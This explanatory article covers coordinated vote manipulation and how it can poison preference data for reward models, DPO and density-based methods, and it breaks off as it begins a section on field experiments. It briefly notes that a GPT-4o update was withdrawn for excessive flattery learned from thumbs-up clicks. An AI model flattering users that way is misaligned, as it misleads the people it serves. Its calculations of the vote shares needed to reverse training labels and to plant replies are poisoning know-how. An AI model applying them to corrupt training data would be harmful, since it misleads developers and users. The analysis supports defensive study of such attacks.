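# Coordinated manipulation of online votes and its effect on systems that learn preferences from them

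## How online approval becomes training data

In coordinated manipulation of online votes, several accounts that appear independent follow a shared plan to change how much approval an item seems to have. Moderators of forums, review sites and polls have long dealt with it. It now also matters to machine learning, because developers of language models and recommender systems treat the same votes as evidence of what people want and train on them.

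Systems learn preferences from acceptance signals, which are recorded signs that people approve of an item. Examples include upvotes, likes, star ratings on reviews, a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, poll votes, and a moderator leaving a comment up. Developers like these signals because websites already hold millions of them, whereas paying people to compare answers one pair at a time is slow and expensive. Each signal carries very little information, though, because it records that a person or a program operating an account pressed a button, but not why.

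Coordinated manipulation takes several forms. Brigading happens when members of a group act together to vote items up or down in a place where they do not normally take part. For example, supporters of a football club might share a link to a rival club's forum and all downvote a post about last night's penalty. Astroturfing is an organised campaign disguised as spontaneous support from ordinary people, as when a restaurant chain asks its staff and their relatives to leave five-star reviews while posing as unconnected diners. Sybil accounts are many accounts controlled by one person or organisation. A resident might use forty of them, each under a different name, to vote repeatedly in a neighbourhood's online poll about a bus stop.

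These forms overlap (an astroturfer may well use Sybil accounts), and the border with ordinary politics is blurry. A trade union that asks its members to vote in a poll has coordinated them, but few people would call that manipulation as long as everyone knows who asked. Brigaders are usually real people who mean their votes, but they distort the sample. The pretence of independence matters to a learning system because the usual statistical models treat every comparison as separate evidence about what people like, so forty votes from one resident are counted as if they came from forty residents.

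### Visibility, training and retrieval

False votes can do damage in three places, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Before any model learns from false votes, they change what people see. Forums put high-scoring items near the top, where more people read them. Herding, the tendency of people to vote in line with the votes they can already see, may then add honest votes to the false ones.

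If a developer downloads a thread with false votes and treats its scores as a record of what people preferred, the false votes become part of the training labels. This is a kind of poisoning, which means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants.

Manipulated votes also change what a chatbot retrieves, meaning the web pages it looks up and quotes when it answers. A misleading comment at the top of a popular thread is easy for it to find. Retrieving the comment doesn't change the chatbot's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. The problem therefore ends once the site removes the comment and search indexes update, whereas a model that learned from a false label keeps what it learned until somebody retrains it.

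Only the change to training labels directly alters a learned preference, but the routes also affect one another. When false votes make a comment prominent, it then collects honest votes, and a developer who scrapes the thread a year later gets both kinds mixed together. A chatbot that repeats an upvoted falsehood may have found it by searching the web, so the repetition alone doesn't establish that anyone poisoned its training.

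### Two comments become a preference pair

Suppose somebody asks a cooking forum how to get a burnt layer off a steel pan. The first reply recommends wire wool and gets a score of 10. A second reply, posted an hour later, suggests simmering water with baking soda and gets 14. A developer can turn the thread into a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one. Here the label marks the baking-soda reply.

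This step discards the margin between the scores. A score of 14 against 10 produces the same label as 1,400 against 10, although five more votes for the lower-scored reply would reverse the first label. The pair also doesn't record who voted or whether the voters had read both replies.

In *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers need to discard pairs of answers with narrow vote margins. They sorted pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by the gap in votes and trained a separate model on each band. The model trained only on gaps of one or two votes scored 63.1% on a benchmark of human judgements, against 62.5% for the model trained only on gaps of eleven or more. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the narrow-gap model trailed by 79.9 to 85.2. They concluded that the gap makes no real difference. Developers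 who therefore keep the narrow-gap pairs will be training on pairs whose order a few votes could reverse.

The next step is the reward model, a model trained on preference pairs to give each response a score that predicts human approval. Developers typically build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which would normally predict the next word, with one that puts out a single number. To connect these numbers to the labels they use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

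$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A an even chance. A lead of 1 gives it about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so a reward model's scores have no absolute meaning.

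Training then adjusts the reward model to make the loss small, and the loss for the pan thread is

$$-\log \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

When a label favors A over B, the loss is about 0.69 if the model scores them equally, 0.13 if it already scores A higher by 2, and 2.13 if it scores B higher by 2. Each training step raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to the probability the model gave to B being preferred, which is 0.12 in the second case and 0.88 in the third. A false label therefore moves the scores most when the model was most confident of the honest answer.

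A single false label does not decide the scores, because training fits them over many similar pairs so that the predicted chances match the observed frequencies. If replies like A win 80% of their comparisons with replies like B, the fitted gap between their scores is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. False votes change the gap by shifting that frequency, and honest comparisons counteract the shift.

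The effect may also extend beyond the thread. A reward model has to score text that nobody has voted on, so it must learn some general feature that separates A from B, perhaps gentler methods or just longer sentences. Wang and colleagues trained a model only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics site, and it scored 83.3 on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, against 84.4 for one trained on votes from the whole network. They take this as a sign that general human preferences carry over from one subject to another. It also suggests that votes on one site can affect a model's judgements about unrelated conversations, though they did not test false votes.

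### From the pair to the language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, means training a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples of the task. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask human labellers to choose between them, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally they let the language model write answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to maximise

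$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from the copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without it the model could wander off into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. When a developer substitutes forum data, the voters stand in for the labellers and human-written comments stand in for the sampled answers. Everything downstream runs as before.

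A developer can also skip reinforcement learning and have the reward model pick the best of several candidate answers each time. False votes would then change which answer the reward model picks, without changing the language model.

DPO, direct preference optimisation, is training a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The derivation is short. The policy that maximises the objective above has a known form,

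$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it runs over every possible answer. But the equation can also be read backwards, to give the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

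The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the language model's own probabilities:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

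This is the reward-model loss with the language model in the reward model's place. Each training step makes the baking-soda reply more likely and the wire-wool reply less likely, relative to the frozen copy, and the step is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. The method spread quickly, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls its objective the foundation of modern preference alignment methods. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the two procedures as equivalent only under an implicit assumption.

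Ideally, the frozen copy used in DPO is the same model that produced the pairs, but no such model exists for forum data because people wrote the comments. The recommended fix is to make one by first training the language model to imitate the preferred responses. Votes then affect training twice, first by selecting the text that the model imitates and later by supplying the labels for the comparisons. DPO also has no separate reward model that developers could examine before using it to train the language model, although they can recover the implied rewards by comparing the model's probabilities with the frozen copy's.

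### Karma as a filter and votes as labels

The best-known early use of forum votes was to select training text for GPT-2, and it involved no preference pairs. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted better text than a raw web crawl could offer, but paying people to sort the web was impractical. Instead, they collected every outbound link on Reddit that had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of net approval. They took this threshold as a rough sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The resulting collection, WebText, drew on 45 million links and contained slightly over 8 million documents, about 40 gigabytes of text, after deduplication and cleaning.

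WebText's threshold of three karma was low. An item's displayed score on Reddit starts at 1, so if karma in WebText means that score, a page needed only two net upvotes to be included. False votes could therefore have added pages to WebText and changed what GPT-2 imitated. GPT-2 could not have learned from them that one answer was better than another, because WebText contained no comparisons.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell and colleagues (2021) used comparisons. High-quality human judgements were scarce, so they tested whether a model could train first on judgements that were easier to collect. They added this stage, called preference model pretraining, between ordinary language-model training and the final fitting on a small set of careful labels. Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million training pairs and Reddit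 1.1 million. Wikipedia supplied another 1.4 million, which measured acceptance through edits instead of votes. When an editor had reverted suspected vandalism, the restored text counted as the better version.

Their treatment of Stack Exchange scores shows how much small choices can affect the training data. They gave each answer a score of $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest whole number, and paired two answers to the same question only when their scores differed. Answers with 10 and 14 upvotes scored 3 and 4 and formed a pair, but answers with 14 and 20 both scored 4 and did not. An answer also gained a full point if the asker accepted it, which on this logarithmic scale is worth about as much as doubling its upvotes. Wang and colleagues, working from the same site four years later, counted acceptance as one extra upvote, so a single account's decision to accept an answer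 carries very different weight in the two datasets.

With only 500 careful pairs for the final fitting, models above roughly a billion parameters did clearly better after the warm-up, even when the final task was as different from Stack Exchange as summarising articles. Converting each ranked pair into separate good and bad examples transferred better than keeping the ranking, by about five percentage points at 500 pairs. Askell and colleagues suspect that this is because a model later has to unlearn part of the ranking it learned in the warm-up. The preference loss transferred badly on its own, and helped consistently only when they also trained the model to imitate the better text in each pair.

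For Reddit, the researchers kept only the subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that they believed had the best data. They left out deleted comments and comments from bots. These filters concern who wrote a comment and would not screen its voters.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which made this kind of data public, contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from baking to legal advice. Stanford's Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built it using a method that goes back to a 2022 paper. Early comments collect more votes simply because more people see them, so the researchers counted comment A as preferred to comment B only if A had the higher score and was posted no earlier. If a later comment has overtaken an earlier one, people probably liked it more. (One line in the dataset's documentation reverses the time order, but the introduction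 and the data fields agree with this version.) The researchers also required the post to have a score of at least 10 and each comment at least 2, and they excluded comments by moderators, deleted users and the original poster.

The pan thread passes the timing rule because the baking-soda reply came later and still scored higher. The rule was meant to correct for exposure, but it also limits one kind of manipulation, a side effect its creators don't discuss. If a campaign raised the wire-wool reply's score from 10 to 15, the earlier comment would be ahead, and SHP would leave the pair out, whereas a dataset with a simpler rule would include it with a false label. To plant a false label in SHP, a campaign has to boost whichever comment came later.

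SHP does not correct for herding. Reddit scores are public and influence later voters, so the Stanford team warn that the collective label may differ from what people would say if they voted without seeing the score. A reward model they trained on SHP and some of Anthropic's data agreed with the labels on 72.8% of test pairs. Some of the remaining disagreement must be noise in the votes. Unlike Wang's group, the Stanford team advise developers to consider dropping pairs with narrow margins. On cooking questions, training only on pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with at most five pairs per post, raised accuracy on most of the test data. That rule would exclude the pan thread, where the scores were 14 and 10.

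### What developers do with votes and clicks now

Developers still train preference models on forum votes. The clearest recent case from a large developer is *WorldPM*. Wang and colleagues first compared sources by training on 800,000 pairs from each. Stack Exchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench, against 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. They then gathered about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models of up to 72 billion parameters. They used the result in Qwen's internal RLHF pipeline and reported gains of 4% to 8% on their in-house evaluations. Most Stack Exchange replies have fewer than 10 upvotes and many have none, so a large share of the labels must depend on a few people's votes.

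Researchers outside the large companies use even more of this data. *PrefPalette* (2025) takes 10,000 comment pairs from each of 680 subreddits, about 6.8 million in all, and labels the comment with more upvotes as preferred. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023) extends the original dataset to Stack Exchange and to between one and ten million examples. *VPO* (2024) trains on the vote counts themselves, converting the two SHP scores into a target probability that one comment is better. With that method, a campaign can affect training without reversing a label, because every vote shifts the target a little.

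At least one major chatbot has learned directly from users' thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that these clicks fed a reward signal used in the GPT-4o update it withdrew for excessive flattery. Little is publicly known about how much weight developers give such clicks today or how they screen them.

Reddit made agreements in 2024 that give Google and OpenAI access to its content, and Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, made one with OpenAI the same year. These licences make it possible to train on vote scores at scale, but they are not evidence that anyone does. A licensee could use the text for ordinary pretraining, or have its chatbot retrieve it, and ignore the votes.

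### Learning from what a community lets stand

All the methods so far need a score on each item. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) propose one that doesn't. They intend it for communities where asking people to label responses would be costly or harmful, such as support forums for people with eating disorders. They start from the idea that the replies a community accepts resemble one another, so a new reply that resembles them is probably acceptable too.

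The method, DGRO, goes as follows.

1. Collect replies that the community has accepted, through moderation, engagement or continued participation, and convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. For a new question, find the 150 earlier contexts whose embeddings lie nearest to it, and take the accepted replies to those.
3. Score each candidate reply $x$ by how crowded its neighbourhood is. A kernel density estimate does this by averaging a similarity function over the 150 accepted replies $x_j$:

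$$\log \frac{1}{150} \sum_{j} K(x, x_j)$$

Each term is large when the candidate lies close to an accepted reply and falls towards zero with distance.

4. Rank the candidates. The one in the denser region becomes the preferred response of a pair, the one in the sparser region becomes the rejected response, and DPO runs on those pairs in the usual way.

Gerard and Volkova used SHP, where the votes are known, to test whether density tracks preference. They hid the labels, scored both comments in each test pair by density, and measured how often Reddit users had preferred the denser one. Random guessing would score 0.50. They compared this method with a version that ignores context and uses a fixed random sample of replies, and with the supervised reward model that the Stanford team had trained on the labels.

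| Subreddit | Test pairs | DGRO's local density | Density without context | Supervised reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| askhr | 395 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| askbaking | 1,544 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| askculinary | 2,563 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| askhistorians | 164 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| changemyview | 1,836 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| asksocialscience | 188 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| asksciencefiction | 1,987 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

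Local density's accuracy ranges from 0.57 to 0.72, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for the supervised model. Local density beats chance in every subreddit. It nearly matches the supervised model on askhistorians, though on only 164 pairs, but is not much better than chance on askculinary, the largest test set. Accuracy tended to rise where the votes were more lopsided, which is consistent with density reflecting a real consensus, but the relationship was statistically significant in only four of the seven subreddits.

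In this test, "acceptance density" measures how typical a reply is of what people write under similar questions, because the pool of reference replies included both winners and losers. The test therefore shows only that typical replies are somewhat more popular, which is a narrower finding than the name suggests. The formula doesn't use vote totals, so once a reply counts as accepted, one with five upvotes has the same weight as one with five thousand.

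They then applied DGRO where no labels exist, to eating-disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums and to Russian-language discussion of conflict on VKontakte. They measured acceptance by upvotes and comment depth on Reddit, replies and retweets on Twitter, replies and thread continuation on the forums, and likes and reposts on VKontakte. Three language models, acting as judges, preferred DGRO's output to that of an off-the-shelf model in 72% to 81% of comparisons, but preferred it to plain imitation of community text in only 53.8% to 57.6%. The 53.8% is the table's figure for the Reddit community, where the paper's text gives 58.8%. The table's figure is 3.8 points above an even split, barely more than its margin of error of 3.1 points. On a sample of 200 examples, the judges matched the majority of human experts 78% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another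 only moderately.

Gerard and Volkova do not recommend DGRO for platform-wide use. They point out that acceptance reflects whoever is active and powerful in a community and leaves out people who only read or who have left. They also warn that adversaries who use coordinated engagement or vote manipulation "can poison the learned preference structure", especially in communities with weak integrity controls. Under the formula, extra votes on a single reply could at most get it accepted, making it one point among 150. To move the density, a group would need many similar replies to count as accepted, which is a different and probably more laborious campaign than pushing one comment past another. Gerard and Volkova ran no attack, so nobody has measured how much more work it would take.

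## What theory says about how many coordinated votes are needed

Honest voters often misread a comment, tap the wrong arrow or vote on a whim. A model trained on enough votes can learn preferences fairly well despite these errors, but it is damaged far more by the same number of coordinated votes.

Suppose 100 people compare two replies, and 60 of them prefer A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If 21 more people vote by tossing a coin, they add an average of 10.5 votes to each side, which shrinks the gap to ln(70.5/50.5), or about 0.33, and leaves A ahead. B would overtake A only if all 21 coins came up B, which has a probability of about one in two million. If those 21 people instead agree beforehand to vote for B, B always wins by 61 votes to 60, although the group casts only 17% of the votes.

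Collecting more votes helps against the coin-tossers, because their errors cancel out more reliably as their number grows, but it doesn't change the share of votes that a coordinated group needs. With 1,000 genuine votes split 600 to 400, the group still wins with about 17% of the total, although it now needs 201 voters instead of 21.

The general formula takes one step. If a share $p$ of $N$ genuine votes favours A, then A leads by $N(2p-1)$ votes. A group that adds this many votes for B produces a tie, and its share of all votes is

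$$\frac{N(2p-1)}{N + N(2p-1)} = \frac{2p-1}{2p}$$

One more vote reverses the order. If the attackers can change existing votes, say by taking over accounts, they need only a share $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, because each changed vote takes one from A and gives one to B.

| Genuine share for A | Share needed if the group adds votes | Share needed if the group changes votes |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2.0% | 1% |
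| 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 75% | 33.3% | 25% |
| 90% | 44.4% | 40% |

Close questions therefore take the fewest coordinated votes to flip. How much harm this does depends on how strongly the voters feel, which vote totals don't show. A 51–49 split can come from two camps that each feel strongly, as on many political questions. It can also come from voters who are nearly indifferent, in which case the error might matter little, since a model that learned the wrong order would leave few people very disappointed.

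The formula assumes that the genuine votes stay fixed while the group votes. Herding would break that assumption. If honest voters followed the false votes, the group would need fewer votes of its own.

Turning each thread into a single label can also reduce the number of votes a group needs. For example, a developer might have 100 threads like the one about the burnt pan. In 80 of them the gentle method leads by 14 votes to 10, and in the other 20 the abrasive method leads by the same margin. A reward model trained on the labels learns that gentle methods win 80% of the time. Five extra votes reverse a thread, so a group can reverse 31 threads with 155 votes, or 6% of the total, and put the abrasive method ahead by 51 labels to 49. If the developer had pooled the votes from all the threads, the group would have needed 241.

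### Planted replies in density-based learning

The calculation is different for DGRO because it scores a candidate reply by its average similarity (from 0 to 1) to 150 accepted replies to similar questions. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how planted replies could affect that score.

Suppose a group gets 15 near-identical replies accepted into the pool of 150. A candidate with the same wording has a similarity of 1 to each of them. If it resembles nothing else in the pool, its density is 15/150, or 0.10. A genuine candidate has an average similarity of 0.05 to the other 135 replies and none to the planted ones, so its density is 135 × 0.05 / 150, or 0.045. DGRO would therefore mark the planted wording as the preferred response, although it makes up a tenth of the pool. Under these assumptions, eight planted replies would be enough.

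The example assumes that every planted reply counts as accepted, that the questions above them are similar enough to put them all in the pool, that nobody removes duplicates, and that the planted wording comes up as a candidate. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that genuine replies barely resemble one another. Gerard and Volkova set the width of their similarity function with the median heuristic, which ties it to the typical distance between replies. In a common form of the rule, two replies at the median distance have a similarity of $e^{-1/2}$, about 0.61. If genuine replies averaged 0.61 in similarity to one another instead of 0.05, the genuine candidate would score about 0.55 and easily beat the planted wording. A group whose replies resembled nothing else would then need 57 of the 150 places. Fifteen copies of an out-of-place reply would therefore probably fail against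 DGRO as published, though copies of a reply that already looked typical could still decide a close comparison.

### One person with many accounts

The calculations so far are in terms of accounts, but one person may hold many. The standard result on this problem comes from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which is about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or do work for one another without a central server. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several computers in case some are hostile, but this helps only if they are different computers. Douceur asked how well a participant could check that they are without a trusted authority.

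The only direct way to check that participants are separate is to give each one a hard puzzle, with a time limit too short for one computer to solve two. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. Unless everyone takes the test at the same time, even a weak attacker can pass it any number of times, one after another. Websites that set a puzzle at sign-up are open to this second attack because people sign up at different times.

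Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a network admits anyone whom $q$ members vouch for, then $q$ colluding members can admit as many invented newcomers as they like. If honest members run their checks at different times, even a single weak attacker can present a new identity to each group of $q$ members in turn and get one false identity admitted per group.

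False identities multiply an attacker's weight. Douceur observed that if a system can tolerate a share φ of false identities and each attacker holds g of them, it can tolerate only a share φ/g of participants being attackers. If 100 honest voters in a neighbourhood poll split 60 to 40, one more resident with 21 accounts can give the minority side a 61 to 60 win, despite being less than 1% of the people voting.

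Douceur concluded that a large network cannot rule out these attacks under realistic conditions without a central authority to certify identities. A website is a central authority of sorts because it issues the accounts, but it usually checks only that the applicant controls an email address or phone number. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* lists trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the problem, but notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive at scale, and the authority must also find and cancel stolen identities.

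For the same reason, limits on each account achieve little when accounts are cheap. If a site allows one vote per item, 21 accounts can cast 21 votes on an item without breaking the limit, and they would also obey a cap of ten votes a day. If an account costs $c$, then $m$ false votes on an item cost about $mc$, and the attacker can reuse the accounts on the next item. Such limits therefore protect the site only to the extent that accounts are expensive.

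### Making accounts earn their influence

In *The Influence Limiter* (2007), Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed a different kind of limit for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings of an item to predict whether a particular user will like it. A rater's reputation limits how far they can move the prediction, and new accounts start with almost no reputation. Once the user has rated the item, raters who improved the prediction gain reputation and those who made it worse lose some.

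Resnick and Sami proved that an attacker's total net damage, measured in prediction error, cannot exceed the number of accounts multiplied by the starting reputation. An attacker can build up reputation by rating honestly and then use it to give a false rating, but by then the honest ratings have improved the predictions by about as much as the false one worsens them. An operator who expects attackers to have thousands of accounts can set the starting reputation very low, but the system then also discards most of the information honest newcomers provide.

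The scheme needs an honest verdict to score raters against. In a recommender system, the user who receives the prediction provides one, but a developer who trains on forum votes has no equivalent. If the developer scored voters by how often they agreed with the final totals, a group large enough to decide those totals would gain reputation from its own false votes. The developer could instead score voters against a small set of comparisons by trusted labellers, but only on the subjects those comparisons covered.

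### A labeller who exaggerates

A person with a single account can also distort a learned preference by misreporting what they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied a setting with $k$ labellers who each compare many pairs of responses. The developer estimates a reward function for each labeller and looks for the policy with the highest average reward. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

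They gave a two-person example in which one person gains by lying. In the burnt-pan case, one labeller cares only about speed and the other only about gentleness. The baking-soda reply scores ½ on both qualities, while the wire-wool reply scores ¾ on speed and 0 on gentleness. If both labellers are honest, baking soda wins with a total of 1 against ¾. If the first labeller pretends to dislike gentleness as much as she likes speed, her reported value for baking soda falls to 0, the totals become ½ and ¾, and the developer chooses wire wool. Her real benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and the other labeller's falls from ½ to 0.

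The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues analysed Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method for combining several people's preferences, and built a case in which one dishonest labeller reduces the average benefit almost to zero. This labeller claims to like a feature intensely, although nobody cares about it, because it accompanies the answer the labeller slightly prefers. The case is extreme because the honest labellers' preferences are so mild that together they weigh no more than this one false report. Forum voters can exaggerate less, since each account adds at most one vote to an item, however strongly its owner claims to feel.

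The proposed remedy replaces the average with a median. Suppose three labellers give gentleness weights of 1, 2 and 9. The average is 4 and the median is 2. If the third labeller raises her weight to 900, the average jumps to 301 but the median stays at 2. She could change the median only by reporting a weight below 2, which would move it away from what she wants. The full method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first estimates each labeller's weights from their comparisons. It then takes the median separately for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. Estimation errors leave some incentive to lie, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller.

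Perfect strategyproofness would cost a great deal of accuracy. Kleine Buening and colleagues derived the cost from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, by which any voting rule that can produce three or more outcomes and that nobody can profitably game must always follow one fixed voter. In the worst case, a strategyproof training method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, which is a tenth with ten labellers. Their median method escapes this result by settling for approximate honesty and by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. Its shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

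$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The first term reflects the difference between a median and an average, and it shrinks as more labellers join. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labellers. To hold it steady when the number of labellers doubles, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each of them. That may be feasible with paid labellers, but many forum users vote too rarely.

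The guarantee also covers only one labeller who deviates alone. Under the independence assumption, only the sign of each feature's median weight matters, and a simple majority of the labellers determines it. If 60 labellers like a feature and 40 dislike it, 21 coordinated accounts that claim to dislike it turn the median negative. Those accounts make up 17% of the total, the same share as in the plain vote count, so the median stops people from exaggerating but doesn't protect against extra accounts.

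### When some share of the pairs is false

Another line of work makes no assumptions about who lies or why. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) supposes that an attacker has corrupted a fraction ε of the preference pairs in a dataset, by reversing the labels or altering the responses. It presents training methods that provably find a near-optimal policy from such data. Because the limit applies to pairs, the guarantee holds for a single liar, a coalition or a person with many accounts, provided that they corrupt no more than a fraction ε of the data.

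The strength of the guarantee depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the behaviours the developer has to choose between. Suppose a dataset has a million pairs and the guarantee allows 1% of them, or 10,000, to be corrupt. If the corrupt pairs were spread evenly, they would hardly matter. But if only 5,000 pairs concern kitchen safety, an attacker could corrupt all of them and stay well within the limit.

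When a question is close, no method can determine from the labels alone which answer people truly preferred. If 51 of 100 labels favour B, the labellers may honestly have split that way, or 60 may have preferred A before an attacker reversed 11 of the labels. The data would be the same in both cases. A near-optimal policy can still be guaranteed, because the guarantee limits how much reward the developer loses, and choosing the wrong side of a close question loses little reward as the model measures it. This guarantee is less reassuring when a close vote hides strong feelings on both sides.

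### Groups that change their own data

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how much a group can achieve when it supplies a fraction α of a firm's training data. Members agree on a signal, such as an unusual bit of formatting in a CV, and add it to their own data together with the label they want the firm's classifier to learn for it. Success, $S(\alpha)$, is the probability that the trained classifier gives this label to a randomly chosen person's data once the signal is present. If the firm trains the best possible classifier, then

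$$S(\alpha) \geq 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

Here ξ is an upper limit on how often the signal occurs in everyone else's data. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly those data favour some other label where the signal occurs. A less accurate classifier lowers the guaranteed success rate.

Suppose the signal occurs in one of every thousand ordinary records and Δ is 1, the worst case for the group. A group that supplies 1% of the data is then guaranteed a 90% success rate. If the signal occurs in one of every hundred ordinary records, the group must supply about 9% of the data for the same guarantee.

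The theorem's reasoning is close to the vote arithmetic. The classifier learns the group's label for the signal if the group adds more examples than the margin by which another label leads among honest examples with that signal. When all the data concern a single question, this condition again gives $(2p-1)/(2p)$. When the signal is rare, few honest examples contain it, so a group that puts the signal in all its examples can supply a large majority of the examples with that signal while contributing only a tiny share of the whole dataset.

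Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 CVs from a platform for freelancers. They trained a language model more than two thousand times to tag CVs with ten skills. When the group changed both its CVs and their labels, it succeeded almost every time with fewer than a hundred altered CVs, a fraction of a percent of the data. It needed a few hundred when members could change only the text. Better-trained models were easier to steer. The group also needed fewer CVs when the researchers scrambled some of the other labels, because this weakened the patterns in the honest data that interfered with the group's signal.

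The inequality gives a minimum level of success, so a smaller group than it requires might still succeed. It also describes people who rewrite their own data, whereas a group that only votes has to work with comments that other people wrote. Hardt and colleagues also proved a result that is closer to the voters' situation. It covers convex training problems, in which any local minimum of the loss is also a global one, and shows that a group can make the firm deploy any model the group chooses, as long as that model is only slightly worse on the honest data. The point about close questions therefore applies to the whole model as well as to a single pair of replies.

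Hardt and colleagues had workers' protests in mind and call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", though they acknowledge that it is technically close to data poisoning. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of how predictions and the people they concern affect one another, mentions research on strategies that would give lesser-known musicians more exposure on streaming services or raise the price of rides on ride-hailing platforms. The theorem applies equally to fraud. A hundred freelancers who each change one CV have the same α as a company that uploads a hundred invented ones. The formula does not account for consent, honesty or the number of people involved, so it cannot be used to judge whether organised voting is legitimate.

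Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) assumes that the firm has a finite sample rather than exact knowledge of its data's distribution, and obtains tighter bounds than the original when the sample grows very large. *Sync or Sink* (2025) allows for imperfect coordination and more than one group. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) considers several groups of equal size that divide a fixed share of the data. Its guarantee becomes harder to meet as the number of groups rises, and disappears when they push the same signal towards different labels with equal force. Rival campaigns may therefore partly cancel out, but it would be unwise for a developer to rely on this.

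### Unknown shares and budgets

These formulas take a website's share of coordinated votes as given, and a developer cannot work it out from the vote totals. A count of 60 to 61 could come from 121 independent people, or from 100 independent people and one more person with 21 accounts. Estimating the share requires other evidence, such as which accounts voted, when, and what else they voted on.

The attacker's budget is just as uncertain. It has to cover the price of accounts and the work of making them look genuine, and it depends on how many the site removes before anyone collects the data. If moderators remove half of them, the resident needs 42 accounts to keep 21 votes. An attacker can also spread the cost over many items, and a company promoting a product can afford more than an individual with a grudge. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) presents a cost model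 for Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, but its figures depend on how that system scores votes and don't apply to a forum that simply adds them up.

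## Field experiments with planted votes

The vote arithmetic so far has left out herding, people's tendency to follow the votes they can already see. Following a crowd is often sensible. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of someone in an unfamiliar city who picks the restaurant with people waiting outside, since those people may know something about the food. People have long exploited this habit. Theatres had claques, people hired to applaud, and dishonest auction sellers use accomplices to bid up the price.

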